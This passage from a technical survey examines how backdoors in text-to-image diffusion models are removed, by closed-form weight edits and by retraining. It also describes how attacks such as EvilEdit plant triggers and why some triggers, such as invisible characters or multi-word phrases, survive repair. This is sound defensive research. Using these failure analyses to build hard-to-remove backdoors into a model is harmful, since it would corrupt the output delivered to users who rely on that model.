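The one-row matrix $(1, 3)$ shows how much the edit depends on the preserve set. An ordinary word with the vector $(1, 0)$ produces an output of 1. The trigger phrase has the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$ and produces $0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6$. The defender wants the trigger to behave like the ordinary word, so both should produce 1.

The ordinary word fixes the first entry of the new row at 1. The trigger then requires $0.8 + 0.6w = 1$, so the second entry, $w$, is $1/3$. UCE's formula gives the same row, $(1, 1/3)$, when the trigger is in the edit set and the ordinary word is in the preserve set.

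For a word that the defender did not list, with the vector $(0, 1)$, the edit reduces the output from 3 to $1/3$. This nearly erases a word unrelated to the backdoor, because including the ordinary word in the preserve set left only the second entry free to change.

A defender who listed no words and relied on the axis vectors, with $\lambda = 1$, would get the row $(0.36, 2.52)$. The unlisted word would keep most of its output, at 2.52. But the ordinary word would fall from 1 to 0.36, and the trigger would fall only to 1.8, halfway to its destination. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring the trigger closer to 1 but allow larger changes elsewhere.

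Real text vectors can differ from one another in far more ways, and UCE does much less damage in practice when the targets are meaningful words. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, with no preserve set beyond the axis vectors. The share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent. The average for the other nine objects hardly changed (78.2 per cent before, 79.8 after).

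The damage builds up over many edits. With 100 artists erased and the rest of a list of 1,000 preserved, the model's FID was 15.09, close to the original 14.49. With 500 erased, the FID was 72.40 and the CLIP score had dropped from 31.32 to 21.06. Gandikota and colleagues also found that when they erased ten artists, they had to explicitly preserve at least 500 others to keep the remaining artists almost unaffected. A defender removing one trigger would make far too few edits to degrade the model as badly as erasing 500 artists did, but would still need to consider which neighbouring words to protect.

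### ReFACT: editing the text encoder

The same idea can be applied earlier, before the prompt reaches cross-attention. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits one matrix in the text encoder, 0.24 per cent of the model's parameters, to update facts the model has learned, such as who "the President of the United States" is.

CLIP's text encoder is a stack of layers, each containing a small two-matrix network that processes every token separately. Arad and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a memory. Its input $k$ works as a key that identifies the subject, and its output $Wk$ is the stored information about it. (These keys and values are separate from those of cross-attention.) To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, they change the matrix to

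$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. The change to the weights is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, estimated from Wikipedia, shows which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text. Its inverse shifts the change towards directions that are rare among those keys.

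The earlier example shows the effect of $C$. The row is again $(1, 3)$, the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the desired output 1. With no information about ordinary text, $C$ would be the identity matrix and the new row would be $(-0.28, 2.04)$. The output for the ordinary word $(1, 0)$ would fall from 1 to $-0.28$. If ordinary text uses the first direction heavily, so that $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, the new row is about $(0.70, 0.74)$. The output for the ordinary word then falls only to 0.70, but the output for the rare word $(0, 1)$ drops from 3 to 0.74 instead of 2.04.

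The defender still has to choose $k_*$ and $v_*$. For the key, Arad and colleagues average the internal representation of the subject's last token over several prompts, such as "An image of the President of the United States". Finding the value takes a short optimisation. They insert a trial vector $v$ in place of the layer's output at that token, encode the edit prompt $s$, and compare the result with the clean encodings of a target text $x_1$ and of unrelated texts $x_2, \dots, x_N$:

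$$v_* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp\big(d(E_v(s), E(x_1))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(E_v(s), E(x_j))\big)}$$

Here $E_v$ is the encoder with the trial vector inserted, and $d$ is the distance between two encodings. The fraction is small when the edit prompt lies near the target and far from the other texts.

On a set of 100 factual edits with ReFACT, images of the edited prompt showed the new fact in 93 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of images for related but unedited prompts stayed correct. FID was 12.47, against 12.67 for the unedited model. On a second dataset, which changed assumptions such as the usual colour of roses, only 79 per cent of images for unedited prompts stayed correct. ReFACT also sometimes altered a person's whole face when the edit concerned one feature. All of these edits were made to models whose encoders had no backdoor.

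### T2IShield's repair

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied both editing methods to backdoors. It detects a suspicious prompt and finds the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt and checking which half still produces the same image. It then treats the trigger as a concept to erase and redirects it to the empty prompt, "". This is meant to let the rest of the prompt alone determine the image.

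They tested 16 triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, eight from Rickrolling the Artist and eight from VillanDiffusion, with 100 triggered prompts for each. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the CLIP similarity between the repaired model's images and normal images for the same prompts without the trigger. The table averages the results for each attack.

| Attack | Measure | Before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT |
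|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | ASR | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Similarity to normal images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | ASR | 98.5% | 41% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | Similarity to normal images | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

ReFACT removed almost every backdoor and brought the images close to normal. UCE stopped the Rickrolling targets from appearing, but the images were hardly closer to normal than before the repair. An edit took about 5 seconds with UCE and 63 seconds with ReFACT on a consumer graphics card.

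In *T2IShield*, the defence invalidated 99 per cent of poisoned samples when the search had already localised the trigger correctly. The search had an F1 score (which combines missed and false findings) of 86 per cent, so the complete procedure would do worse.

Some of the VillanDiffusion triggers are everyday words, such as "coffee" and "kitty". The similarity measure's comparison images come from prompts without the trigger, so a repaired model scores well if it ignores the word "coffee" altogether. That would be a fault for a user who wants a picture of coffee, and neither measure would detect it.

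*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested T2IShield on other triggers, using long captions like those in photograph collections. One Rickrolling trigger never worked after the repair, and another still worked in 16 per cent of generations as judged by CLIP. VillanDiffusion's trigger "latte coffee" still had an ASR of 95 per cent. T2IShield's search returns a single token under its published settings, which may be why this two-word trigger survived. However, the tests cover the whole procedure, so they cannot show whether the localisation or the edit was at fault. Two triggers planted by Textual Inversion still worked in 34 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the trigger and the judge.

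In the same tests, EvilEdit's attack success rate was at most 5 per cent after T2IShield's repair. This is no evidence that the repair worked, because Chew and colleagues found that EvilEdit's success rate on long captions was already zero without any defence.

### Why some triggers are hard to edit

The *T2IShield* paper attributes UCE's poor results to the triggers' lack of meaning. Erasure methods target objects and styles, whereas a backdoor trigger may be just a Cyrillic letter. The paper suggests that ReFACT can edit such a token because the text encoder represents it distinctly enough, while cross-attention does not.

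The zero-width space, an invisible character that Li and colleagues used as the one-token trigger for BadT2I, is an extreme case. Because it adds nothing to a caption, its text vector may well be close to those of many other tokens, with only a small part of its own. UCE can then redirect it in two ways, both harmful. It can edit the shared part, which changes the output of every token that has that part, or it can protect the shared part through the preserve set, which means the whole change has to come from the small remainder.

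In the worked example, the trigger's output had to fall by 1.6, and the trigger had a component of 0.6 that the preserved word did not share. The second weight therefore had to fall by $1.6/0.6 \approx 2.7$. If the unshared component had been 0.1, the weight would have had to fall by 16, drastically changing the output for any other word with a component in that direction. A small unshared component would explain why UCE badly damaged ordinary images when Wang and colleagues used it on a one-token BadT2I trigger in *Backdoor Sentinel*, but someone would have to measure the vectors to check this.

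UCE failed on some ordinary words as well as invented ones, so lack of meaning cannot explain all its failures. After the edit, the ASR stayed at 100 per cent for "coffee", "kitty" and the invented word "mignneko", but fell to 5 per cent for "latte". Two features of the encoder could also explain the failures.

In CLIP's text encoder, each token takes in information from the tokens before it, so the vectors for later words and for the end marker that CLIP adds to every prompt can carry traces of the trigger "coffee". UCE aligns only the last token of the edited phrase, so a denoiser trained to respond to "coffee" might still pick up these traces. ReFACT can block more of them because it changes the trigger's representation inside the encoder, before the remaining layers pass it on to later tokens.

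For Rickrolling, the more likely problem is that UCE edits cross-attention rather than the text encoder. The poisoned encoder largely replaces the user's description with the attacker's before a triggered prompt reaches cross-attention, so an edit there can suppress the attacker's target but cannot recover the image the user described. This is consistent with all eight Rickrolling results, in which UCE reduced the ASR to zero but left similarity roughly unchanged. ReFACT edits the text encoder itself, which would explain its similarity of 0.90.

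Wang and colleagues found that ReFACT handled BadT2I's single-token trigger well but often failed on multi-token triggers such as the sentence "I like this photo." ReFACT's formula stores a new value under one key, taken from the last token of the subject, so the other tokens may still carry enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

### EvilEdit and the missing dog

*EvilEdit: Backdooring text-to-image diffusion models in one second* (2024) plants a backdoor with the same operation that UCE uses to remove one. The attack is fast because the operation has a closed-form solution. It differs from the repair only in the choice of destination. The attacker puts "beautiful dog" in the edit set and makes "zebra" the destination. With one trigger vector and axis vectors of weight 1, UCE's formula reduces to the one given earlier for attacks of this type.

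This makes it tempting to think that a second edit can undo the first. Let $W$ be the clean matrix, $W'$ the matrix after the attack and $W''$ the matrix after the repair. If both edits succeed fully,

$$W' c_{\text{dog}} = W c_{\text{zebra}}, \qquad W'' c_{\text{dog}} = W' c_{\varnothing}$$

where $c_{\text{dog}}$ is the vector for "beautiful dog" and $c_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for the empty prompt. The phrase now has the same key and value as no text at all, so the zebra disappears. To bring the dog back, the repair would need $W c_{\text{dog}}$, the phrase's original output. That quantity appears in neither equation. The attack overwrote it, and the defender has only $W'$.

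UCE could also redirect the trigger to another description of a dog instead of the empty prompt, provided that the attack had left that description intact. A close synonym may not be intact, because an edit to a matrix also affects every vector that overlaps with the trigger's. Chew and colleagues found that a model with the trigger "beautiful cat" still produced a zebra when they asked for a "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat).

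Their own defence, PEPPER, rewrites the user's prompt to avoid the affected region. A language model generates wording that is distant in meaning but describes something that looks similar, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee", and adds some harmless detail. PEPPER does not change the weights, so the backdoor remains. But UCE could map the trigger to a phrase found this way, so that the trigger would produce a sensible picture instead of an empty one. The phrase would have to be specific enough, since "beige beverage" could also describe drinks other than coffee.

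An owner with a clean copy of the original model can do better by using the clean copy's output for the trigger, $W c_{\text{dog}}$, as the desired value. If the owner has not trained the cross-attention matrices since downloading the model, copying the clean ones back is simpler and undoes EvilEdit completely. The edit is useful when the owner has fine-tuned those matrices, because it can restore one phrase and keep most of the fine-tuning.

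### Replacing the text encoder

A clean copy is even more useful when the backdoor is in the text encoder. Many models built on Stable Diffusion use the same public CLIP encoder, so an owner can often replace the suspect weights with the originals from a trusted source. This removes every backdoor in the encoder without the owner needing to know the trigger or the target.

Replacing the poisoned text encoder with the original should barely affect image quality, because Rickrolling never changes the denoiser, which still works with the original encoder's vectors. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* criticises attacks on the text encoder for having essentially no effect on the diffusion process, which limits how far they can tamper with images. This limitation also means that defenders have nothing left to repair after replacing the encoder.

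A clean copy also helps an owner who cannot replace the encoder because they have trained it on their own subjects. They can run the same texts through both encoders and look for texts whose encodings differ far more than usual. A single-character trigger like Rickrolling's should stand out, since the attack moves its encoding to that of an unrelated text. The owner's training will have moved some encodings too, but mostly those of words the owner recognises. ReFACT could then edit the suspicious character's encoding and leave the rest of the encoder almost unchanged.

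Replacing the text encoder with a clean one can fail if the attacker has trained both the encoder and the denoiser, as in Hydra. This would remove the part of the backdoor in the encoder, but the denoiser might still respond to the trigger word's ordinary encoding. The denoiser might also work less well with an encoder it wasn't trained with.

### Backdoors beyond the reach of these edits

None of these methods can remove a trigger in the starting noise, because the keys and values depend only on the prompt.

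If a text backdoor is in other parts of the denoiser, such as its convolutional layers, editing the encoder or the cross-attention matrices can still stop the trigger's signal from reaching those parts. ReFACT succeeded against VillanDiffusion this way. But the learned response stays in the denoiser, so later replacing the edited encoder with a fresh copy could bring the backdoor back, whereas the same step removes the backdoor from a Rickrolling model.

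SemBD stores its backdoor in the same matrices that UCE edits. But to remove it with UCE, the defender would have to include enough descriptions of the trigger scene in the edit set to cover every other way of describing it. The defender would also have to protect ordinary prompts about the same animals and places.

### Sparse and selective edits

Concept erasure has continued to develop, and some of the newer methods try to make more selective changes. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, argue that UCE spreads tiny changes over the whole matrix, which makes it less effective on large models. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the absolute weights to UCE's loss $L$:

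$$J(W) = L(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

The extra term rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations, usually 1,000 times. It takes a gradient step on UCE's loss, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting those that would cross zero to exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the cross-attention weights end up at zero.

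Novello and Tonello tested SPACE on artistic styles, nudity and celebrities, not on backdoors. When they erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, SPACE removed more of it than UCE did, but also weakened Picasso's style, which it was supposed to preserve. SPACE lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts from 33.81 to 30.00, while UCE lowered it only to 33.56. For Picasso prompts, SPACE lowered the score from 34.06 to 27.85, and UCE lowered it to 33.68.

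The method penalizes the size of the weights rather than the size of the change, so it produces a sparse matrix instead of a small edit. Deleting most of the cross-attention weights is drastic for an owner who has only one bad phrase to fix. LocoEdit, one of the methods compared in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, is closer to what such an owner needs because it changes only the layers and heads most responsible for the target concept.

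Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, deal with the problem of shared structure directly. A value vector for Snoopy also contains features common to all cartoon characters, so erasing the whole vector harms Mickey Mouse. Their method, CARE, collects the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$ and replaces the target's value $t$ with

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

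The inverse reduces the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily, much as $C^{-1}$ does in ReFACT. A smaller $\gamma$ protects the kept concepts more. CARE then subtracts the component along $d$ from any value vector that resembles the target.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on characters, styles and celebrities. When they erased Snoopy, CARE produced a lower FID for Mickey Mouse than AdaVD, the earlier method that removes the whole vector (4.43 against 5.72), and erased Snoopy slightly better. When they erased both characters together, Mickey Mouse became harder to remove. A trigger such as the zero-width space would be a demanding test, because subtracting what it shares with ordinary tokens might leave very little to erase. CARE works during generation and does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without it would still have the backdoor.

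## Retraining a text-to-image model to ignore its trigger

A closed-form edit changes what a phrase contributes to cross-attention, but the calculation does not account for the image the denoiser generates. A defender can instead train the denoiser by gradient descent on its noise predictions. This takes longer than solving an equation, but it can correct the response to a trigger wherever the attacker put it in the denoiser. Training requires a target for the denoiser to match on triggered prompts, and obtaining one is most of the difficulty.

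### Concept erasure by fine-tuning

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, a forerunner of UCE that removes a concept by training. It reverses classifier-free guidance, the standard technique for making an image follow its prompt closely. With guidance, the sampler runs the denoiser twice at each timestep, once with the prompt $c$ and once without a prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1:

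$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)]$$

The bracket represents what the prompt adds to the picture. ESD trains the model to subtract it. The derivation starts from the distribution of images that the edited model should have, where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

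The more strongly the original model associates an image with $c$, the less probable that image becomes. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$. Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

A diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for these gradients, so the same expression in terms of $\epsilon$ becomes the training target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later erasure paper that uses ESD as a baseline, writes out the full loss. With $e_0$ for the original model's prediction without a prompt and $e_c$ for its prediction with the prompt $c$, it simplifies to

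$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \big[(1+\eta)\,e_0 - \eta\,e_c\big] \big\rVert^2$$

The procedure needs only the name of the concept. In each iteration, the model being trained partly denoises an image for the prompt $c$, a frozen copy of the original model makes the two predictions used in the target, and one gradient step updates the trained model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 iterations. Their ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits erasing an artist's name. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoiser and weakens a concept even when the prompt does not mention it.

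ESD usually damages neighbouring concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier's average recognition rate fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent for the erased object and from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent for the other nine. Some erasures were also incomplete. For example, the model stopped drawing crosses on churches but still drew the churches. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 per cent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 per cent. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses ESD-x as a baseline.

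### Why a trigger needs a positive example

ESD's loss trains the model to avoid a concept. This may be enough for removing an artist's style, since many other styles would be acceptable. But a user whose prompt contains a trigger wants the specific picture that the rest of the prompt describes.

Suppose the denoiser predicts a single number: 0 without a prompt, 1.0 for "a castle on a hill", and 1.6 for the same prompt with a trigger that adds a patch. The repaired model should predict 1.0 for the triggered prompt. If the defender puts the whole triggered prompt into the ESD loss with $\eta = 1$, the target is $2 \times 0 - 1.6 = -1.6$, which steers the model away from the castle as well as the patch. If the defender erases only the trigger phrase, the loss includes no prompt with a castle, so it doesn't directly constrain what the edited model predicts for the triggered prompt.

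*All but One* (2023) criticises ESD on similar grounds, noting that it tends to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated. If that happened with a backdoor, the trigger would produce a different wrong picture.

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built their erasure method around what the model should generate instead. The user names an anchor concept, usually a broader one, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. The method then pairs an anchor prompt $c$ with a target prompt $c^*$ that differs only in the concept to remove. A noised image $x_t$ of the anchor goes into both of the following losses, shown here in squared form and without their timestep weights:

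$$L_{\text{model}} = \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) \rVert^2$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the first prediction fixed during training. The model-based loss trains the model to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it already responds to "cat". The noise-based loss is ordinary diffusion training on mislabelled pairs, where the caption mentions Grumpy Cat but the picture shows another cat. Kumari and colleagues found that the model-based version learned faster and did less harm to related concepts. They also tried raising the ordinary loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, which only pushes the model away from it. With longer training, that model drifted towards generating noise.

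When a backdoor's trigger is a separate token, the anchor is easy to find because it is the same prompt without the trigger. In the castle example, $L_{\text{model}}$ has the correct target of 1.0. Each repair below either uses one of these two losses or involves no training.

### Spatial Attention Unlearning

A group at the University of Southern California developed two methods for a defender who knows the trigger phrase but has neither the original training data nor a clean model. It tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with BadT2I backdoors. The trigger adds a patch to the top left corner of the image in the pixel version and turns the whole image black and white in the style version.

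Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, describe their method, SAU, as a comparison of attention patterns on clean and triggered prompts. Its formulas work on latents, the arrays of features inside the denoiser. The defender generates many images with and without the trigger and subtracts the mean latents:

$$h_t = \mu_p - \mu_c, \qquad A_t = \lVert h_t \rVert$$

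Here $\mu_p$ is the mean for triggered prompts and $\mu_c$ the mean for clean ones. Averaging blurs out castles and puppies because their positions vary between pictures, but it preserves a patch that is always in the same corner. The activation map $A_t$ is therefore large in that corner.

For each new image, SAU measures the cosine similarity between its latents and this map. Thresholding the result gives a primary mask $m_p$ over the worst affected regions, and thresholding a blurred version gives a wider secondary mask $m_s$. A sigmoid function softens the edges of both. The method then mixes the triggered latents $h_p$ with the clean latents $h_c$:

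$$h_{\text{final}} = h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s) + \alpha\,h_c\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_s$$

A final blur hides the joins. The weights in this formula do not always add to one. Where both masks are close to 1, the clean latents enter with weight $1.5\alpha$. Where only the secondary mask is close to 1, they enter with weight $0.5\alpha$ and nothing else contributes. No value of $\alpha$ makes both totals equal to one, so the mixture must change the strength of the latents in at least one of these regions.

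Jha and colleagues report that SAU removed the patch from every one of more than 100 test images. The CLIP-IQA score, which uses CLIP to estimate how good an image looks, rose from 0.6496 for the backdoored model to 0.7023. For the style backdoor, they give no removal rate and describe the result as partial mitigation. This fits the method's design, because a change of colour affects the whole picture and leaves no region to mask.

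A more basic limitation is that SAU repairs one image at a time and leaves the backdoor in place. Despite the word "unlearning", the published equations contain no training loss or weight update. The mixture also requires $h_c$, which comes from running the model on the prompt without the trigger. A defender who can do that already has a clean image of what the user wanted, so deleting the trigger from the prompt would give the same result without masks or blurring.

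### SKD-CAG: the backdoored model as its own teacher

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, do change the weights. Their method is called Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance, or SKD-CAG. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Here the teacher is the backdoored model with the clean prompt $s$, and the student is the same model with the prompt $s \oplus \rho$, which includes the trigger $\rho$. The prediction loss is the mean squared difference over the $W \times H \times C$ values of the predicted noise:

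$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{WHC}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{teacher}}(x_t, s, t) - \epsilon_{\text{student}}(x_t, s \oplus \rho, t) \rVert^2$$

This has the same form as Kumari and colleagues' model-based loss, with the clean prompt as the anchor. It is also the text-trigger counterpart of Elijah's removal loss and, like that loss, relies on the backdoored model behaving well on clean inputs.

The second loss compares cross-attention maps. If $M^n$ is the map for token $n$ and the prompt has $N$ tokens,

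$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert M^n_{\text{teacher}} - M^n_{\text{student}} \rVert^2, \qquad L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{attn}}$$

The teacher's prompts don't contain the trigger, so it produces no attention map for the trigger's tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes for this map. Gaussian noise scatters the trigger's attention over the image, a black image reduces it to zero, and the map of a random word inserted in the trigger's place makes the trigger's attention resemble that of ordinary text.

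They compared these versions with plain distillation (SKD), ESD, and fine-tuning on the original images paired with captions that contained the trigger. People judged whether the patch or style was gone from images generated from 100 prompts containing the trigger.

| Method | Pixel backdoor removed | CLIP-IQA | Style backdoor removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
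| ESD | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| Fine-tuning on original images | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| SKD, no attention loss | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

ESD did badly, as the castle example would suggest. It blurred the whole picture and left most patches in place. Longer training helped little. ESD removed 9 per cent of pixel backdoors after 200 epochs, 20 per cent after 400 and 13 per cent after 600. The distillation methods needed only 75 epochs.

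Most of the improvement comes from the positive example. Plain SKD already removed 97 per cent of the patches, and attention guidance raised this to 100 per cent at best. That gain of three images in 100 could easily be chance. On the style backdoor, guidance helped slightly with a black image as the target and hurt with Gaussian noise. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also argue that guidance keeps the picture closer to the original model's output, but their evidence is a set of sample images. CLIP-IQA cannot test this claim, because an image can look good without resembling the original.

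Varying $\alpha$ clarifies the roles of the two losses. On 50 prompts, removal was 97 per cent at $\alpha = 0.3$, 100 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.7. At $\alpha = 1$, where only the attention loss remains, it was zero. The attention maps do not include the value vectors, so training that corrects only the maps can leave the trigger's contribution intact and spread over the picture.

The random-word version probably failed because its losses conflict. The prediction loss trains the model to draw as though the trigger were absent, while the attention loss trains it to attend to the trigger as it would to a real word. Adding the attention loss to plain SKD reduced the removal rate from 97 to 45 per cent.

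Another test weighted the attention loss by $t/T$, which gave it the most weight near the start of generation, when the model determines the image's layout. Images looked slightly better, but some of the backdoor remained. The weighting also halves the attention loss on average, so the test does not isolate the effect of timing.

The defender may know only part of the trigger. In tests where the full trigger was "New Trigger", training with "New" alone removed 99 per cent of patches, and training with "Trigger" alone removed 95 per cent. These results are encouraging for defenders who can locate only one of a trigger's tokens. However, each repair trains the model to ignore an ordinary English word, and the paper does not test how this affects requests for a new car or the New York skyline.

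The same concern is more serious when the trigger is an ordinary phrase whose meaning the attack has replaced. If the trigger is "beautiful dog", removing it from "a beautiful dog on a beach" would leave "on a beach" as the clean prompt, and the teacher would train the student to leave out the dog. The defender could use "a dog on a beach" instead, if the attack had not also damaged the word "dog". Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested only triggers that contribute nothing to the scene.

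### TNC-Detox: one suspicious prompt

Wang and colleagues designed TNC-Detox, the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, for a defender who has a suspicious prompt but does not know which of its words form the trigger. It begins with their detector, which measures how much the predicted noise changes from one timestep to the next:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\, \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

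This quantity changes steadily for ordinary prompts but jumps when a backdoor diverts the image towards its target. The detector estimates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the change at each timestep from 500 clean prompts. It flags a timestep when the change exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$, where $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the most variable timesteps to 6 at the steadiest. The repair then covers the timesteps from the start of generation to the last one flagged.

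The detector's accuracy varies by attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it classified 94 per cent of prompts correctly for BadT2I with a one-token trigger and 91 per cent with a sentence as the trigger, but only 74 per cent for EvilEdit and 75 per cent for a backdoor planted with DreamBooth. An owner may have to collect several suspicious prompts and look at the pictures they generate to confirm that one activates the backdoor.

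The repair has three stages:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes 100 longer versions of the suspicious prompt. It may add scenery, objects or events before and after the original text but must keep that text word for word, so the trigger survives even though nobody knows what it is.
2. A separate reference model draws a clean picture $x_{\text{ref}}$ for each version, and the backdoored model draws a poisoned one, $x_{\text{poison}}$.
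3. Training adds noise to both pictures at a timestep from the chosen range and updates the backdoored model on a sum of two losses.

The first loss is the noise-based loss of Kumari and colleagues, and the second is the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the two noised pictures:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c_p) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{decouple}} = \cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c_p),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t}, t, c_p)\big)$$

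The prompt $c_p$ contains the trigger in every case, and the total is $L_{\text{ref}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{decouple}}$.

The regression loss trains the model to produce correct pictures from triggered prompts. The reference picture shows everything the prompt describes, so the defender does not need to separate the trigger from the rest of the prompt. This also works when the backdoor replaces a phrase's meaning, since the reference model still draws a dog for "beautiful dog".

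The path-decoupling loss is less intuitive because it rewards the model for denoising the poisoned picture badly. Training adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both pictures, so an accurate denoiser would make the same prediction for both, and the cosine between the predictions would be 1. Suppose that the noise is $(1, 0)$ and the model predicts it perfectly for both pictures. The total loss is then $0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. If the prediction for the poisoned picture changes to $(0, 1)$ while the other stays the same, the total falls to zero. After this training, a sampler that starts to drift towards the target no longer gets the predictions it needs to reach it.

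Regression alone trains the model only on noised versions of clean pictures, not on the half-formed images in a triggered generation, which already lean towards the target. Wang and colleagues warn that the decoupling loss may reduce image quality somewhat, because it disrupts the old generation path without showing the model a correct one.

The retraining ran for 50 updates with two pictures each and took about three minutes on one data-centre GPU. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of the full method with that of two reduced versions, one that drops the decoupling loss and one that keeps both losses but trains at every timestep.

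| Backdoor | Before repair | Regression loss only | Both losses, all timesteps | Both losses, chosen timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 0% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 54.4% | 41.8% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 4% |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 39.6% | 23.8% | 2% |

The full method trained on variations of one prompt, but the repair also worked on scenes outside the training data when tested with 500 triggered prompts for each attack. It also restored much of the lost meaning in the EvilEdit model's images, lowering the FID on triggered prompts from 134 to 60.

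Wang and colleagues conclude that the decoupling loss is critical, and it clearly helps in a short repair. But Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues used the same kind of regression when they fine-tuned on original images, and this removed 97 per cent of patches after 200 epochs. Although the two groups used different triggers and judged success differently, their results together suggest that decoupling mainly saves training time.

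The attack success rate stayed at zero with anywhere from 10 to 200 versions of the suspicious prompt. Using more versions steadily improved the quality of images generated from triggered prompts and slightly improved ordinary images, but the gains levelled off by 200.

### Training at the affected timesteps only

The repair trained only on the first 20 per cent of the denoising sequence for both BadT2I backdoors, and on the first 60 per cent for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. The choice of early timesteps is partly supported by an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors on limited ranges of timesteps. The attack never succeeded when they used only timesteps 0 to 400 out of 1,000, which come last in generation, but it succeeded every time with timesteps 400 to 1,000. By the late stages of generation, the contents of the picture are settled and the model is only refining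 details.

The most detailed comparison uses the BadT2I backdoor with the sentence trigger.

| Timesteps trained | Updates | ASR | Triggered FID | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 0 | 100% | 56.29 | 41.19 |
| All | 50 | 41.8% | 56.67 | 44.73 |
| All | 100 | 5.2% | 53.11 | 46.96 |
| All | 200 | 0.3% | 52.08 | 50.62 |
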